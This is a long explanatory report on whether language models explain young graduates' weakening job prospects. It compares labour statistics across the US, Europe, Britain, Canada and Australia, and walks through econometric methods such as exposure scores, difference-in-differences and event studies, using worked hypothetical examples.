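The Institute's employment rates, again as twelve-month averages, put all the groups side by side.

| Change in employment rate, in percentage points | January 2019 to March 2026 | July 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Young people without degrees | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Everyone | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Ages 25 to 54 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

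Whether graduates or non-graduates have done worse depends on the month the comparison starts. Since March 2024, for instance, the graduates' rate has not changed, while the non-graduates' rate has fallen by 1.8 points. The claim that a degree no longer protects young people is therefore weak, at least when it comes to having a job.

The row for everyone includes people of retirement age, whose growing numbers pull the employment rate down, so the young look almost typical beside it. Since 2019, the employment rate has fallen by more than two points for young graduates, and more than two and a half for young non-graduates, relative to people aged 25 to 54. Both groups have lost ground from either starting date, and because these are employment rates, the losses include people who have stopped looking for work.

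## Has graduate unemployment risen in other advanced economies?

Young graduates' position in the job market has worsened relative to other workers' in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States, and in all four places the decline began before the pandemic. There is less evidence that their own unemployment rate has risen. In the EU, a larger share of recent graduates has a job than ten years ago, and in Britain, young people with and without degrees have fared about equally badly since 2022.

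### One measure, four economies

Unemployment among young graduates has risen relative to the overall rate in all four economies since before the pandemic, according to *From resilience to risk* (2026). This is a chapter of the yearly employment report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. It compares the unemployment rate of people aged 23 to 29 who have finished studying and hold at least a bachelor's degree with the rate for everyone aged 15 to 64 outside education.

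The OECD repeated the calculation for people aged 22 to 25 without a university degree. Their position relative to the whole workforce worsened significantly in Canada and the United States, but not in Australia or the euro area. In Australia it has improved since mid-2024.

These economies had different slumps, recoveries and education systems, so the trend they share is good evidence that the causes of the American trend are not purely American. *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), an OECD summary for general readers, goes further and describes a widening gap across the organisation's member countries. Evidence from four economies cannot support that claim, especially as Britain, Japan and Korea are not among them.

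The OECD also tested the AI explanation with this comparison. It used LinkedIn data on the hiring of people with AI skills to estimate when firms in each country began using language models heavily, which gave dates between mid-2023 and early 2024. The trend in the graduates' gap did not change at that point in any of the four economies, and the OECD concludes that language models are unlikely to be the main cause of the widening. The test would detect only a large effect, because hiring of people with AI skills is a rough guide to how a bank or law firm handles junior work, and the OECD's four-quarter averages blur any sudden change.

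The OECD's education statistics show much less change in graduate unemployment. *How does educational attainment affect participation in the labour market?* covers people aged 25 to 34 with tertiary education, meaning any completed course above secondary school, including short college courses. On average across member countries, about 5 percent of them were unemployed in 2024, no more than in 2019. Their advantage over less educated people of the same age hardly changed, although the share of the age group with a tertiary qualification grew from 45 to 48 percent.

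Both findings can be right. An age band that runs to 34 dilutes a rise in unemployment at the start of careers. If unemployment rose by 2 points among graduates aged 25 and 26 and nobody else, the rate for the whole band would rise by only about 0.4 points. Young graduates can also keep their advantage over less educated people of their own age while both groups do worse relative to workers in their forties.

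### More Europeans in work after their studies

According to Eurostat figures reported by the Cyprus Mail, 83.0 percent of the EU's recent graduates aged 20 to 34 had a job in 2025, up 7.5 percentage points from 2014. Eurostat's *Employment rates of recent graduates* (2024) defines a recent graduate as someone who completed upper secondary school or anything higher one to three years before the survey and is no longer in education or training. The group therefore includes people without university degrees, such as a 20-year-old electrician who recently finished vocational school. The figure is also an employment rate, so it doesn't measure unemployment or underemployment.

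For people with tertiary education alone, the employment rate was 79.5 percent in 2014, 85.1 in 2019, 87.7 in 2023 and 87.0 in 2025. That is again a gain of 7.5 points, but three quarters of it came before 2020, and starting from 2014 makes the gain look larger because Europe was just emerging from its debt crisis. Trading Economics' *Unemployment rate from 25 to 29 years*, which republishes Eurostat data, shows that the unemployment rate for everyone in that age group peaked at 15.6 percent in 2013 and reached a record low of 8.1 percent in 2024.

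Even measured from 2019, the employment rate of recent tertiary graduates rose by 1.9 percentage points, while the rate for young American graduates fell by one point over roughly the same years.

Everyone in the European figures left education within the past three years, so they also allow a comparison of people at the same stage. The employment rate of tertiary graduates exceeded that of people with a secondary qualification by 8.9 percentage points in 2018, about 11.5 in 2020, 9.6 in 2023 and 9.8 in 2025. The gap grew when the pandemic struck and shrank in the recovery, much as the graduate advantage in the United States has usually done, and it is no smaller now than before the pandemic. Between 2023 and 2025, the employment rate fell by 0.7 points among the tertiary graduates and by 0.9 among the others.

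The European graduates in the OECD's comparison could therefore have fallen behind relative to others without doing badly themselves. This happened in the United States between 2015 and 2019, when unemployment fell among young graduates but fell faster among everyone else.

Statistics on graduates of all ages are a poor guide to this question. Yanatma (2025), in *Educated but still unemployed*, found that the gap between the EU's general and graduate unemployment rates narrowed between 2004 and 2024, when the rates were 5.9 and 3.8 percent. But a gap in percentage points shrinks in a recovery even if both rates fall by the same proportion. Yanatma therefore also gives the ratio of the two rates, which was 1.55 in 2024. According to Trading Economics' *Unemployment rates of the population aged 25-64*, the graduate rate fell from 6.4 percent in 2013 to 3.5 in 2024 and then edged up to 3.6.

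Of the 33 countries in Yanatma's comparison, only Turkey had a higher unemployment rate among graduates than in the general population in 2024, at 9.2 against 8.8 percent. This has happened in Turkey in 12 years since 2011, and never in any of the other countries. The number of public universities in Turkey rose from 53 in 2003 to 129 in 2018, and OECD officials told Yanatma that the number of graduates had grown faster than the number of jobs that need a degree. Turkey shows that graduates can lose their advantage across a whole workforce without AI, but its university expansion was far more abrupt than any in western Europe.

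Eurostat publishes unemployment rates for people under 25 with tertiary education, and they vary widely. The table shows 2025 figures from *Youth unemployment based on education*, a compilation by the Slovak institute IZ Bratislava.

| | Under-25s with tertiary education | All under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| France | 13.2% | 18.6% |
| Spain | 20.1% | 26.5% |
| Sweden | 16.2% | 26.5% |
| Italy | 19.8% | 21.0% |
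| Denmark | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Turkey | 27.0% | 15.7% |

Unemployment among young graduates is lower than in their age group as a whole in France, Spain and Sweden, about the same in Italy, and higher in Denmark and Turkey. These rates are too erratic to show when a trend began, because few Europeans have finished a degree and started looking for work by 24, so each rate depends on a small number of interviews. For the second quarter of 2025, IZ Bratislava's *Unemployment rate of youth with tertiary education* gives a French rate of 8.7 percent, 4.5 points below the one in the table. Some countries also lack recent figures, with the latest available dating from 2020 for Britain and 2015 for Bulgaria.

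### The euro area since 2023

Young people in the euro area have fared worse than other workers since 2023, which led the European Central Bank to ask whether AI was to blame. *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026) reports that overall unemployment fell by 0.3 percentage points between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, to 6.3 percent. Among people under 25, unemployment was 15.1 percent in early 2026, 0.6 points above its 2023 average. Among people aged 25 to 29, a group with far more graduates, it barely changed, from 8.9 percent in early 2023 to 9.0 percent in early 2026.

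They then asked whether youth employment was weaker than the economy could explain. Using data since 2008, they estimated how employment growth usually responds to output growth, a version of Okun's law. Employment of workers under 25 grew much faster than this relationship predicted in 2022 and 2023, but its growth has been slightly weaker than predicted since late 2024. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva read this as a return to normal after a hiring boom.

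Information and communication technology is an exception. Employment of under-25s in that sector fell by 18.6 percent in three years, compared with 5.3 percent in professional services and 3.1 percent in finance, and the fall was larger than the sector's growth would predict. An AI effect should appear early in this sector. But the OECD notes that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and a correction would produce the same pattern. Industry, where language models have far fewer uses, has also recently lost more young workers than its weak output would predict.

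In October 2025, a central bank survey asked unemployed young people with tertiary education whether it was a better or worse time to look for work than a year earlier. The share who said it was worse was 23 points higher than the share who said it was better. They mainly blamed a shortage of suitable openings. Young people without tertiary education were less negative, though both groups had similar views of the economy and of the pay on offer.

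### Britain's trouble reaches non-graduates too

British statistics focus on young people not in employment, education or training (NEET). The share of 16-to-24-year-olds who were NEET rose from 10.8 percent in 2022 to 12.8 percent at the end of 2025, about the same as in 2015. The EU's rate, which covers ages 15 to 29, fell from 15.2 percent in 2015 to 11.0 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Fewer young people not in work or education in 2025* (2026).

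The survey behind the British rate has become unreliable, as its response rate fell to about 13 percent in 2023. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, therefore checked it against tax and benefit records in *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026). The records also showed that youth employment had worsened. The share of 16-to-24-year-olds on an employer's payroll fell from 54.9 to 50.6 percent in the three years to December 2025, a loss of 330,000 workers. This 4.3-point fall was not far short of the 5.4-point fall in the financial crisis. Payroll employment fell by 4.8 points between 2022 and 2025 among 22-to-24-year-olds, the ages at which most British graduates start work, compared with 1.1 points among 18-to-21-year-olds.

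Payroll records do not show who has a degree, so the IFS used the survey to compare graduates and non-graduates who had left education in the previous two years. Since 2006, a NEET rate of 15 percent among the graduates has typically coincided with a rate of about 25 percent among the non-graduates, and that relationship has not changed since 2022. The IFS concludes that the downturn has not hit graduates disproportionately.

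The comparison suits the question because both groups are newcomers, but the survey sample is small. It included only about 450 NEET young people of all kinds in late 2022, so few of them can have been recent graduates, and the survey could miss a moderate extra loss for graduates. The IFS also points out that two causes might offset each other, with AI reducing jobs for graduates while a higher minimum wage reduced them for everyone else, or that graduates might be taking jobs from non-graduates.

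Britain sets lower minimum wages for young workers and has been raising them quickly. After inflation, the minimum for 18-to-20-year-olds rose by 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and the minimum for 16- and 17-year-olds rose by 18 percent and then 13 percent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies used two comparisons to test whether such increases reduce young people's employment. The first compared neighboring ages. In 2021 the minimum rose by 7 percent in real terms for 23-year-olds and not at all for 22-year-olds, yet employment at the two ages continued to move together. The second compared regions, since a national minimum affects more workers where wages are low. Young people's employment did not fall more in the regions most exposed to the 2024 and 2025 increases than elsewhere.

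Most of the regional estimates were slightly positive, but they are so imprecise that in three of the six versions the margin of error includes the entire fall in youth employment. The IFS says only that other causes probably contributed, not that the minimum wage was harmless. The case for blaming the minimum wage is even weaker for graduates, because the steepest increases went to people too young to have a degree and few graduate jobs pay near the minimum.

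The UK's April 2025 increase in employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages, does not match the timing of the fall in young people's employment. Employment of 21-to-24-year-olds had been falling steadily since the end of 2022, two years before the government announced the increase, and the decline did not change pace at the announcement or when the increase took effect. The tax costs employers proportionately more for low-paid staff, and under-21s are largely exempt, which would fit the larger employment losses at 22 to 24.

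A weak economy seems to explain only part of the British rise. From 2006 to 2022, each extra percentage point of unemployment among people aged 25 to 64 went with a NEET rate about 1.5 points higher. The NEET rate is now one point higher than this relationship predicts, and more than two points higher when the IFS uses payroll data for adults. The Resolution Foundation, another British think tank, attributes just over half of the increase since 2019 among 18-to-24-year-olds to the business cycle. A slump should also hurt young and older workers in the same regions. Since 2022 there has been no such link for young people as a whole, but there has been one for 22-to-24-year-olds, about half as strong as in the pandemic. Joblessness among British graduates therefore looks more like the result of an ordinary slump than joblessness among teenagers does.

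### Canada and Australia

Canada resembles the United States most closely, since the position of young people, with or without degrees, has worsened relative to the workforce as a whole. Youth unemployment there reached 15 percent in September 2025, the highest in 15 years outside the pandemic, according to Education News Canada (2026). Vacancies for jobs that ask for a bachelor's degree and less than three years' experience fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, though 2022 was the height of a hiring boom.

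Another explanation is specific to Canada, where, according to the OECD, a record increase in temporary residents in 2023 disproportionately enlarged the young working-age population. More people competing for the same entry-level jobs would raise unemployment among young graduates and non-graduates alike.

Australia is the clearest case of a problem confined to graduates. The unemployment gap for young graduates has widened since before the pandemic, while the gap for young people without degrees has recently been closing.

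The next table sets the countries side by side. The measures differ, so it is safer to compare directions than sizes.

| | Group | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Graduates aged 22–27 | Unemployment rate minus general rate | −0.8 points in 2015, +0.1 in 2019, +1.0 in year to March 2026 |
| Australia, Canada, EU | Graduates aged 23–29 | Unemployment rate minus general rate | Moving against graduates since before the pandemic |
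| EU | Tertiary graduates aged 20–34, one to three years after finishing | Employment rate | 85.1% in 2019, 87.7% in 2023, 87.0% in 2025 |
| Euro area | Everyone aged 25–29 | Unemployment rate | 8.9% in early 2023, 9.0% in early 2026 |
| Britain | Everyone aged 22–24 | Share on an employer's payroll | Down 4.8 points, 2022 to 2025 |
| Britain | Everyone aged 16–24 | NEET rate | 10.8% in 2022, 12.8% in late 2025 |

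### What a common cause would predict

Language models reached all these countries at about the same time, as did the post-pandemic rise in interest rates. Both came too late to have started the decline abroad or in the United States.

Much of the apparent divergence between the United States and the euro area since 2023 comes from general economic conditions. Between July 2023 and March 2026, unemployment among young American graduates rose by 1.3 points, 0.6 more than the overall American rate. The euro area's rate for ages 25 to 29 rose by only 0.1 points, but its overall rate fell by 0.3, so the younger group's rate rose by 0.4 points relative to the overall rate. If about half of that group has tertiary education, and unemployment among the other half moved with the overall rate, the relative rise for graduates was about 0.8 points.

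This estimate is rough because it uses rates rounded to a tenth of a point and relies on the assumption about non-graduates, which the OECD's flat line for the euro area supports only for ages 22 to 25. Still, it suggests that the relative loss in Europe may be as large as in the United States, and that a stronger job market has kept it from showing in the headline rates.

The evidence is less consistent on whether graduates in particular are affected. The OECD's comparison suggests that they are in Australia and the euro area, but the two groups it compares are at different stages of their careers. When researchers compare people who have all just left education, graduates' disadvantage disappears. British graduates have fared no worse than other school and college leavers since 2022, and EU graduates have lost slightly less ground than people with secondary qualifications since 2023. In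 the US, unemployment has risen more among new entrants to the labour market without degrees than among those with them. This points to a shortage of openings for all beginners, at least in recent years.

Such a shortage could have several causes that rich countries share. One is a general slowdown in hiring, and the OECD adds that young workers more often hold fixed-term contracts, which are the easiest to end. Lambert and Schindler (2026), who studied hiring in four countries, attribute the weakness to remote work, not AI. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva think the evidence for the euro area is not yet enough to attribute it to either. An AI effect that did not depend on education would also fit the British and European figures, but it would have to reach the shop, warehouse and building jobs that many school leavers take, and language models can do little of that work.

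## How can an AI effect be separated from other causes?

Offices went remote in 2020, interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Any of these changes could have made employers warier of hiring beginners, and so could explain a worsening in young graduates' job prospects after 2022. Economists therefore look for differences between workers. If AI is responsible, prospects should have worsened more for people whose tasks a language model can do than for other people, and the decline should have grown as employers adopted the technology.

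### When employers began to use AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

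About half of the increase in reported business use of AI since late 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and in November 2025 began asking about any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which made little visible difference.

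Measured adoption also depends on whom the survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Because large firms use AI more, those firms employed 32 percent of workers. In a November 2025 survey of individuals, summarized in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 percent used generative AI for work. Only this last figure would include a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot without the employer's knowledge.

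These dates limit how large an early AI effect could have been. Suppose firms using AI hire 20 percent fewer beginners and other firms change nothing. Total hiring of beginners then falls by 0.8 percent if the firms using AI account for 4 percent of beginners' jobs, and by 6.4 percent if they account for 32 percent. For the effect to be large in early 2023, either a few firms would have had to cut hiring drastically or many firms would have had to stop hiring in expectation of AI.

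*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that no release date cleanly divides the years before AI from the years after it, partly because of expectations and partly because the technology has improved continuously. The paper cites estimates that the length of the longest task a model can complete half the time used to double roughly every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. An AI effect should therefore build up over time, so a sudden drop in late 2022 is weak evidence for AI and a continuing decline is somewhat better evidence.

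### Scoring occupations

Few sources record a worker's age, occupation and use of AI together. Most studies therefore give each occupation an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of its work a language model could do.

The most common scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time needed for each task in the O*NET occupation database by at least half. In the version that most labor studies use, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, half if it would take additional software built around the model, and zero otherwise. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks, and four count fully, four half and two zero, the occupation scores (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6. Frank and colleagues, using a related version, report averages from 0.07 for construction workers to 0.74 for computer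 and mathematical occupations.

These scores reflect raters' judgments of what a model could do, made before models could carry out long tasks on their own. The Anthropic Economic Index instead measures use, by matching conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to O*NET tasks. To turn this into a score, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) scales each occupation's share of conversations by its number of workers. The index also separates conversations in which AI does a task for the person from those in which it helps the person do it. Only the first kind clearly threatens a beginner's job.

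Usage scores also have faults. The Anthropic index covers one company's customers, so an occupation may score low because its members prefer another chatbot. Weak hiring can also increase AI use. A law firm that takes on fewer trainees for financial reasons may have its senior lawyers draft documents with AI instead.

Exposure scores poorly predict who uses AI. In *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026), exposure alone accounts for 14 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations, while an index that also includes the costs of labor and AI accounts for almost 60 percent. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about individual tasks for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and also found that exposure scores only partly explain use. If the errors in a score are random, they mix affected and unaffected occupations together, so a study will tend to underestimate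 the effect of AI.

### Comparing changes

The basic tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. A hypothetical example has four groups of workers, each with 1,000 people at the end of 2022.

| | End of 2022 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Young, other occupations | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |
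| Older, exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,040 | +4% |
| Older, other occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

Among the young, the estimate is −10 − 8 = −18 percentage points. The same data also give a gap of 17 percent, because exposed employment is now 900 and would be 1,080 if it had kept pace with the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use this second measure in their headline, but earlier versions of their paper led with a regression estimate, so the headline figures from different versions are not directly comparable.

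The calculation removes anything that affects both groups of young workers equally, such as a recession that cuts all hiring by the same proportion, so it cannot detect a loss that AI causes across the whole economy. Movement between the groups also distorts the estimate. Suppose 100 would-be analysts become sales assistants instead, so that exposed employment falls to 900 and other employment rises to 1,100. The estimate is −20 points, although nobody is out of work and half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. An estimate for occupations therefore cannot be converted directly into points of graduate unemployment.

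A third comparison uses older workers in the same occupations. In the table, their exposed jobs grew by 6 points less than their other jobs, so something other than age must have held exposed occupations back, perhaps a slump in the industries that employ them. Subtracting this gap from the young workers' gap gives −18 − (−6) = −12 points, the loss specific to young people in exposed jobs. If AI helps experienced workers, however, the subtraction overstates the harm to beginners, because it counts the older workers' gain as part of the young workers' loss.

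A general hiring slowdown can also affect the results even after all these subtractions, because occupations recruit at different ages. Suppose that an occupation requiring a degree hires everyone at 22 and has equal numbers of workers aged 22, 23, 24 and 25. If it hires 40 percent fewer people for one year, this group shrinks by 10 percent, since the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave it. A warehouse that recruits at 18 can cut hiring by the same proportion and still keep its number of workers aged 22 to 25 for a while, because its 21-year-olds turn 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond by checking jobs that do not need a degree, where the entry ages are more alike.

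Many studies estimate how much more an outcome changed for each step up in the exposure score, rather than comparing two groups. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. This method relies on the same assumptions as the two-group comparison.

### Event studies and pre-trends

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that, but an event study can show whether they moved in parallel before AI appeared. It repeats the calculation for every month or year against the same base date and plots the results. Here are three imaginary histories of the gap between exposed and other occupations, in percentage points relative to 2022.

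| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Steady decline | +9 | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Fading boom | −9 | +3 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |

Comparing only 2022 and 2025 would give −9 in every case. An AI effect would look like the sudden break. The steady decline began before 2022 and continued at the same pace afterward, so AI may have added nothing. In the third row, exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and have since returned to where they were in 2019. A fading boom can explain the gap's fall only down to its old level, so data from before 2020 are needed to recognize one. Payroll records show such a boom, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the decline has since gone well beyond reversing it.

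The choice of base year can decide the result. The fading boom produces no loss when measured from 2019, but a loss of 12 points when measured from 2021. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses 2019 as its base, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use November 2022. Fairlie and Wu consider the choice so difficult that they compare 2026 with each of the four years before it.

A decline that began before ChatGPT's release is evidence against AI as the cause, though older AI tools might explain a small one. GitHub's Copilot, a program that completes code as a programmer types, became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues reply that Copilot can hardly have affected lawyers or office staff, whose unemployment risk rose at about the same time.

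A flat trend before 2022 is some evidence of an AI effect but doesn't prove it, because another cause may have begun at nearly the same time. Interest rates started rising only eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues accounted for how exposed occupations respond to interest rates, the apparent effect of the release on unemployment risk disappeared.

### Two causes in the same jobs

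Language models and remote work both affect people who work at computers. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by exposure to each and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If a study measures only AI exposure, its estimate will include part of the effect of remote work:

estimate = true AI effect + (remote-work effect × slope)

The slope is how much more remotable an occupation tends to be when its AI exposure is one unit higher. Suppose that AI reduces young people's employment by 1 percentage point in the occupations it affects, that remote work reduces it by 4 points, and that the slope is 0.8. The estimated AI effect is then −1 + (−4 × 0.8) = −4.2 points, more than four times the true effect. Twenty imaginary occupations show where the number comes from.

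| Type of occupation | Number | Example | AI effect | Remote-work effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor remotable | 9 | Electricians | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed only | 1 | Bank tellers | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remotable only | 1 | Family therapists | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Both | 9 | Software developers | −1 | −4 | −5 |

Nine of the ten exposed occupations can be done remotely, compared with one of the ten others, so the slope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Employment fell by an average of 4.6 points in the exposed occupations and 0.4 points in the rest, a difference of 4.2. A study that measured only exposure would therefore report an effect of −4.2, and one that measured only remote work would report −4 + (−1 × 0.8) = −4.8. The two causes would seem about equally strong, although the effect of remote work is four times that of exposure.

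The solution is to compare occupations that are alike in whether they can go remote. Among those that cannot, tellers lost 1 point more than electricians, and among those that can, developers lost 1 point more than therapists. Both comparisons recover the true AI effect. A regression that includes both AI and remote work does the same for many occupations at once.

But the estimate now depends on tellers and therapists, because the other eighteen occupations don't help separate the two causes. If banks also closed branches, and tellers lost 4 points instead of 1, the estimated AI effect would change from −1 to −2.5. Competent studies that account for both causes can therefore disagree. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find an AI effect after adjusting for remote work, while in Lambert and Schindler's data that effect mostly disappears.

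Errors in the AI exposure score also bias the estimate more when a study controls for a correlated cause such as remote work. Suppose that random error makes up a fifth of the variation in the score, and that true exposure has a correlation of 0.8 with remote work. A study of AI alone would underestimate the AI effect by a fifth. A study that included an accurate measure of remote work would underestimate it by about two fifths and attribute some of the missing effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations to see whether this could explain their result and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

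### Why controlling for education is different

Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 percent of workers with a degree. Controlling for education would help account for problems graduates may have had for other reasons, such as growing competition from other graduates or poor teaching during the pandemic. But it could also hide part of AI's effect, because a degree may be part of the reason AI affects a job. Language models are best at knowledge that people can write down, and universities mostly teach that kind of knowledge.

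The next table gives hypothetical changes in young people's employment. Graduate occupations make up four fifths of the high-scoring occupations and one fifth of the low-scoring ones.

| | High AI score | Low AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate occupations | −10% | −6% |
| Other occupations | −4% | 0% |

High-scoring occupations lost 8.8 percent on average and low-scoring ones lost 1.2 percent, an estimated gap of 7.6 points without controlling for education. The estimated gap falls to 4 points when comparing occupations with the same education.

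Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The first is that AI caused a loss of 4 points in high-scoring occupations, and an oversupply of graduates caused a further loss of 6 points in every graduate occupation. In that case −4 is correct, and the larger estimate wrongly includes the effect of the oversupply. The second is that AI caused every loss in the table, but the score does not fully capture its effect on graduate work. In that case −4 understates AI's effect, because the control has removed part of it.

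More data of this kind cannot show which of the two histories is correct, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a range. Their estimate for young workers in the most exposed jobs is about −18 points without the education control and −9 with it. Reporting both is more honest than picking one, but the true effect lies between them only if nothing else is distorting both estimates.

To separate the effect of AI from that of an oversupply of graduates, researchers can also look at occupations that employ few graduates, where an oversupply should matter less. Timing can help too, since the number of graduates grows slowly and AI use has grown fast. Comparisons within a single firm remove shocks that affect the whole firm, such as a lost contract, but they also remove the effect of AI if it leads the firm to hire fewer people of every kind.

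### How much a survey can detect

A survey takes a simple random sample of 1,000 young graduates who are working or looking for work, and finds that 6 percent are unemployed. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points either way. In about 19 of 20 such surveys, the true rate would lie within the margin of error.

A comparison of unemployment rates has a wider margin of error than a single rate, because each rate adds its own sampling error. The change between two surveys of 1,000 graduates has a margin of about 2.1 percentage points. A difference-in-differences uses four rates, which raises the margin to about 2.9 points if the groups are the same size. Dividing the 1,000 graduates into five equal groups by AI exposure leaves 200 in each, and each group's rate then has a margin of 3.3 points.

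The CPS household survey probably includes more than 1,000 young graduates in the labor force. If they make up 2 to 3 percent of the 110,000 people in its monthly sample, there are 2,200 to 3,300 of them, and the margin of error on their unemployment rate is 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The real margin is larger, since some households do not respond and the survey selects addresses in clusters. Averaging several months reduces the margin less than it would if each month's sample were new, because most of the people in one month's sample were also in the previous month's.

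According to the Economic Policy Institute's figures, young graduates' position relative to all workers has worsened by only about 0.5 points since 2022. An AI effect of that size would be too small to detect in one month's data. If a study with a margin of error of 3 points finds no statistically significant effect, a large effect is unlikely, but the study provides almost no evidence about a small one.

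Payroll data largely solve the problem of small samples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. But these employees are not a random sample of American workers, because they all work for firms that buy ADP's services. Those firms tend to be larger than average, and their employees are more often in exposed occupations. Adding more records from the same firms would not correct either bias. The American Community Survey is nationally representative and much larger than the CPS, but its estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 still has a margin of error that runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points.

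### Graduates without an occupation

AI exposure is scored by occupation, and new graduates often don't have an occupation. The Current Population Survey (CPS) classifies unemployed people by their last job, so those who have never worked count in the overall unemployment rate but not in any occupation's rate. Frank and colleagues point out that unemployment benefit records have the same gap.

A subtler error affects graduates who worked while at university. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who waited tables as a student and now cannot find work as an analyst is counted as an unemployed waiter.

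Suppose exposed occupations have 1,000 workers and 40 unemployed people (a rate of 3.8 percent). Less exposed occupations have 1,000 workers and 60 unemployed people (5.7 percent). AI then leads employers in the exposed occupations to leave 30 entry-level posts empty. Of the 30 graduates who would have filled them, 10 have never worked and 20 last worked in restaurants or shops.

| | Before | After |
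|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40 of 1,040 (3.8%) | 40 of 1,010 (4.0%) |
| Less exposed occupations | 60 of 1,060 (5.7%) | 80 of 1,080 (7.4%) |

Unemployment barely changes in the occupations where the jobs disappeared, and it rises by 1.7 percentage points in the others. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore make it look as if AI had reduced unemployment. The result of any test that relates unemployment to AI exposure by occupation, including one of Fairlie and Wu's, depends on how it classifies people who have not yet had a graduate job.

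Counting hires or employees instead of the unemployed avoids this error, because everyone in such data has a current job. But the data leave out people who found no job, and job titles can be missing. About 30 percent of the ADP sample has no job title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill these in where they can from the same worker's records in other months. Another solution is to look at what graduates studied, which works even for people who have never had a job. Frank and colleagues used millions of course syllabi to measure how much of a graduate's education overlaps with what language models can do.

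### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

A more direct approach compares employers that have adopted AI with those that have not, instead of using exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large Danish surveys of chatbot use to government employment records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. This design measures actual use, and it compares people in the same occupation, so problems across office work do not show up as an effect of AI.

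The weakness of comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is that firms choose whether to adopt it. If firms using AI increased their young staff 4 points faster than other firms last year, but had been growing 6 points faster before they adopted it, the 4-point gap would not show that AI helped young workers. An event study can reveal such a pre-trend, but it could not separate the effect of AI from that of a new chief executive who decided to buy AI tools and cut junior staff in the same month.

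Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of these studies by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026), which names three difficulties besides the firms' own choice:

- Measures of adoption are crude. The Census question treats a company where one person writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has automated its customer service.
- Firms may act before they adopt. In U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of businesses were using AI and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. If some of the future users have already stopped hiring, the comparison group has changed too, and the estimated effect shrinks.
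- Firms affect each other. If an adopter wins clients from a rival, hires 10 beginners and forces the rival to shed 10, the comparison shows a difference of 20 jobs when the total has not changed.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that, across sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialized software. A study that compares sectors therefore cannot distinguish the effect of AI from the effect of being a digital business. Comparing firms within a sector should work better, provided that they differ in AI use for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

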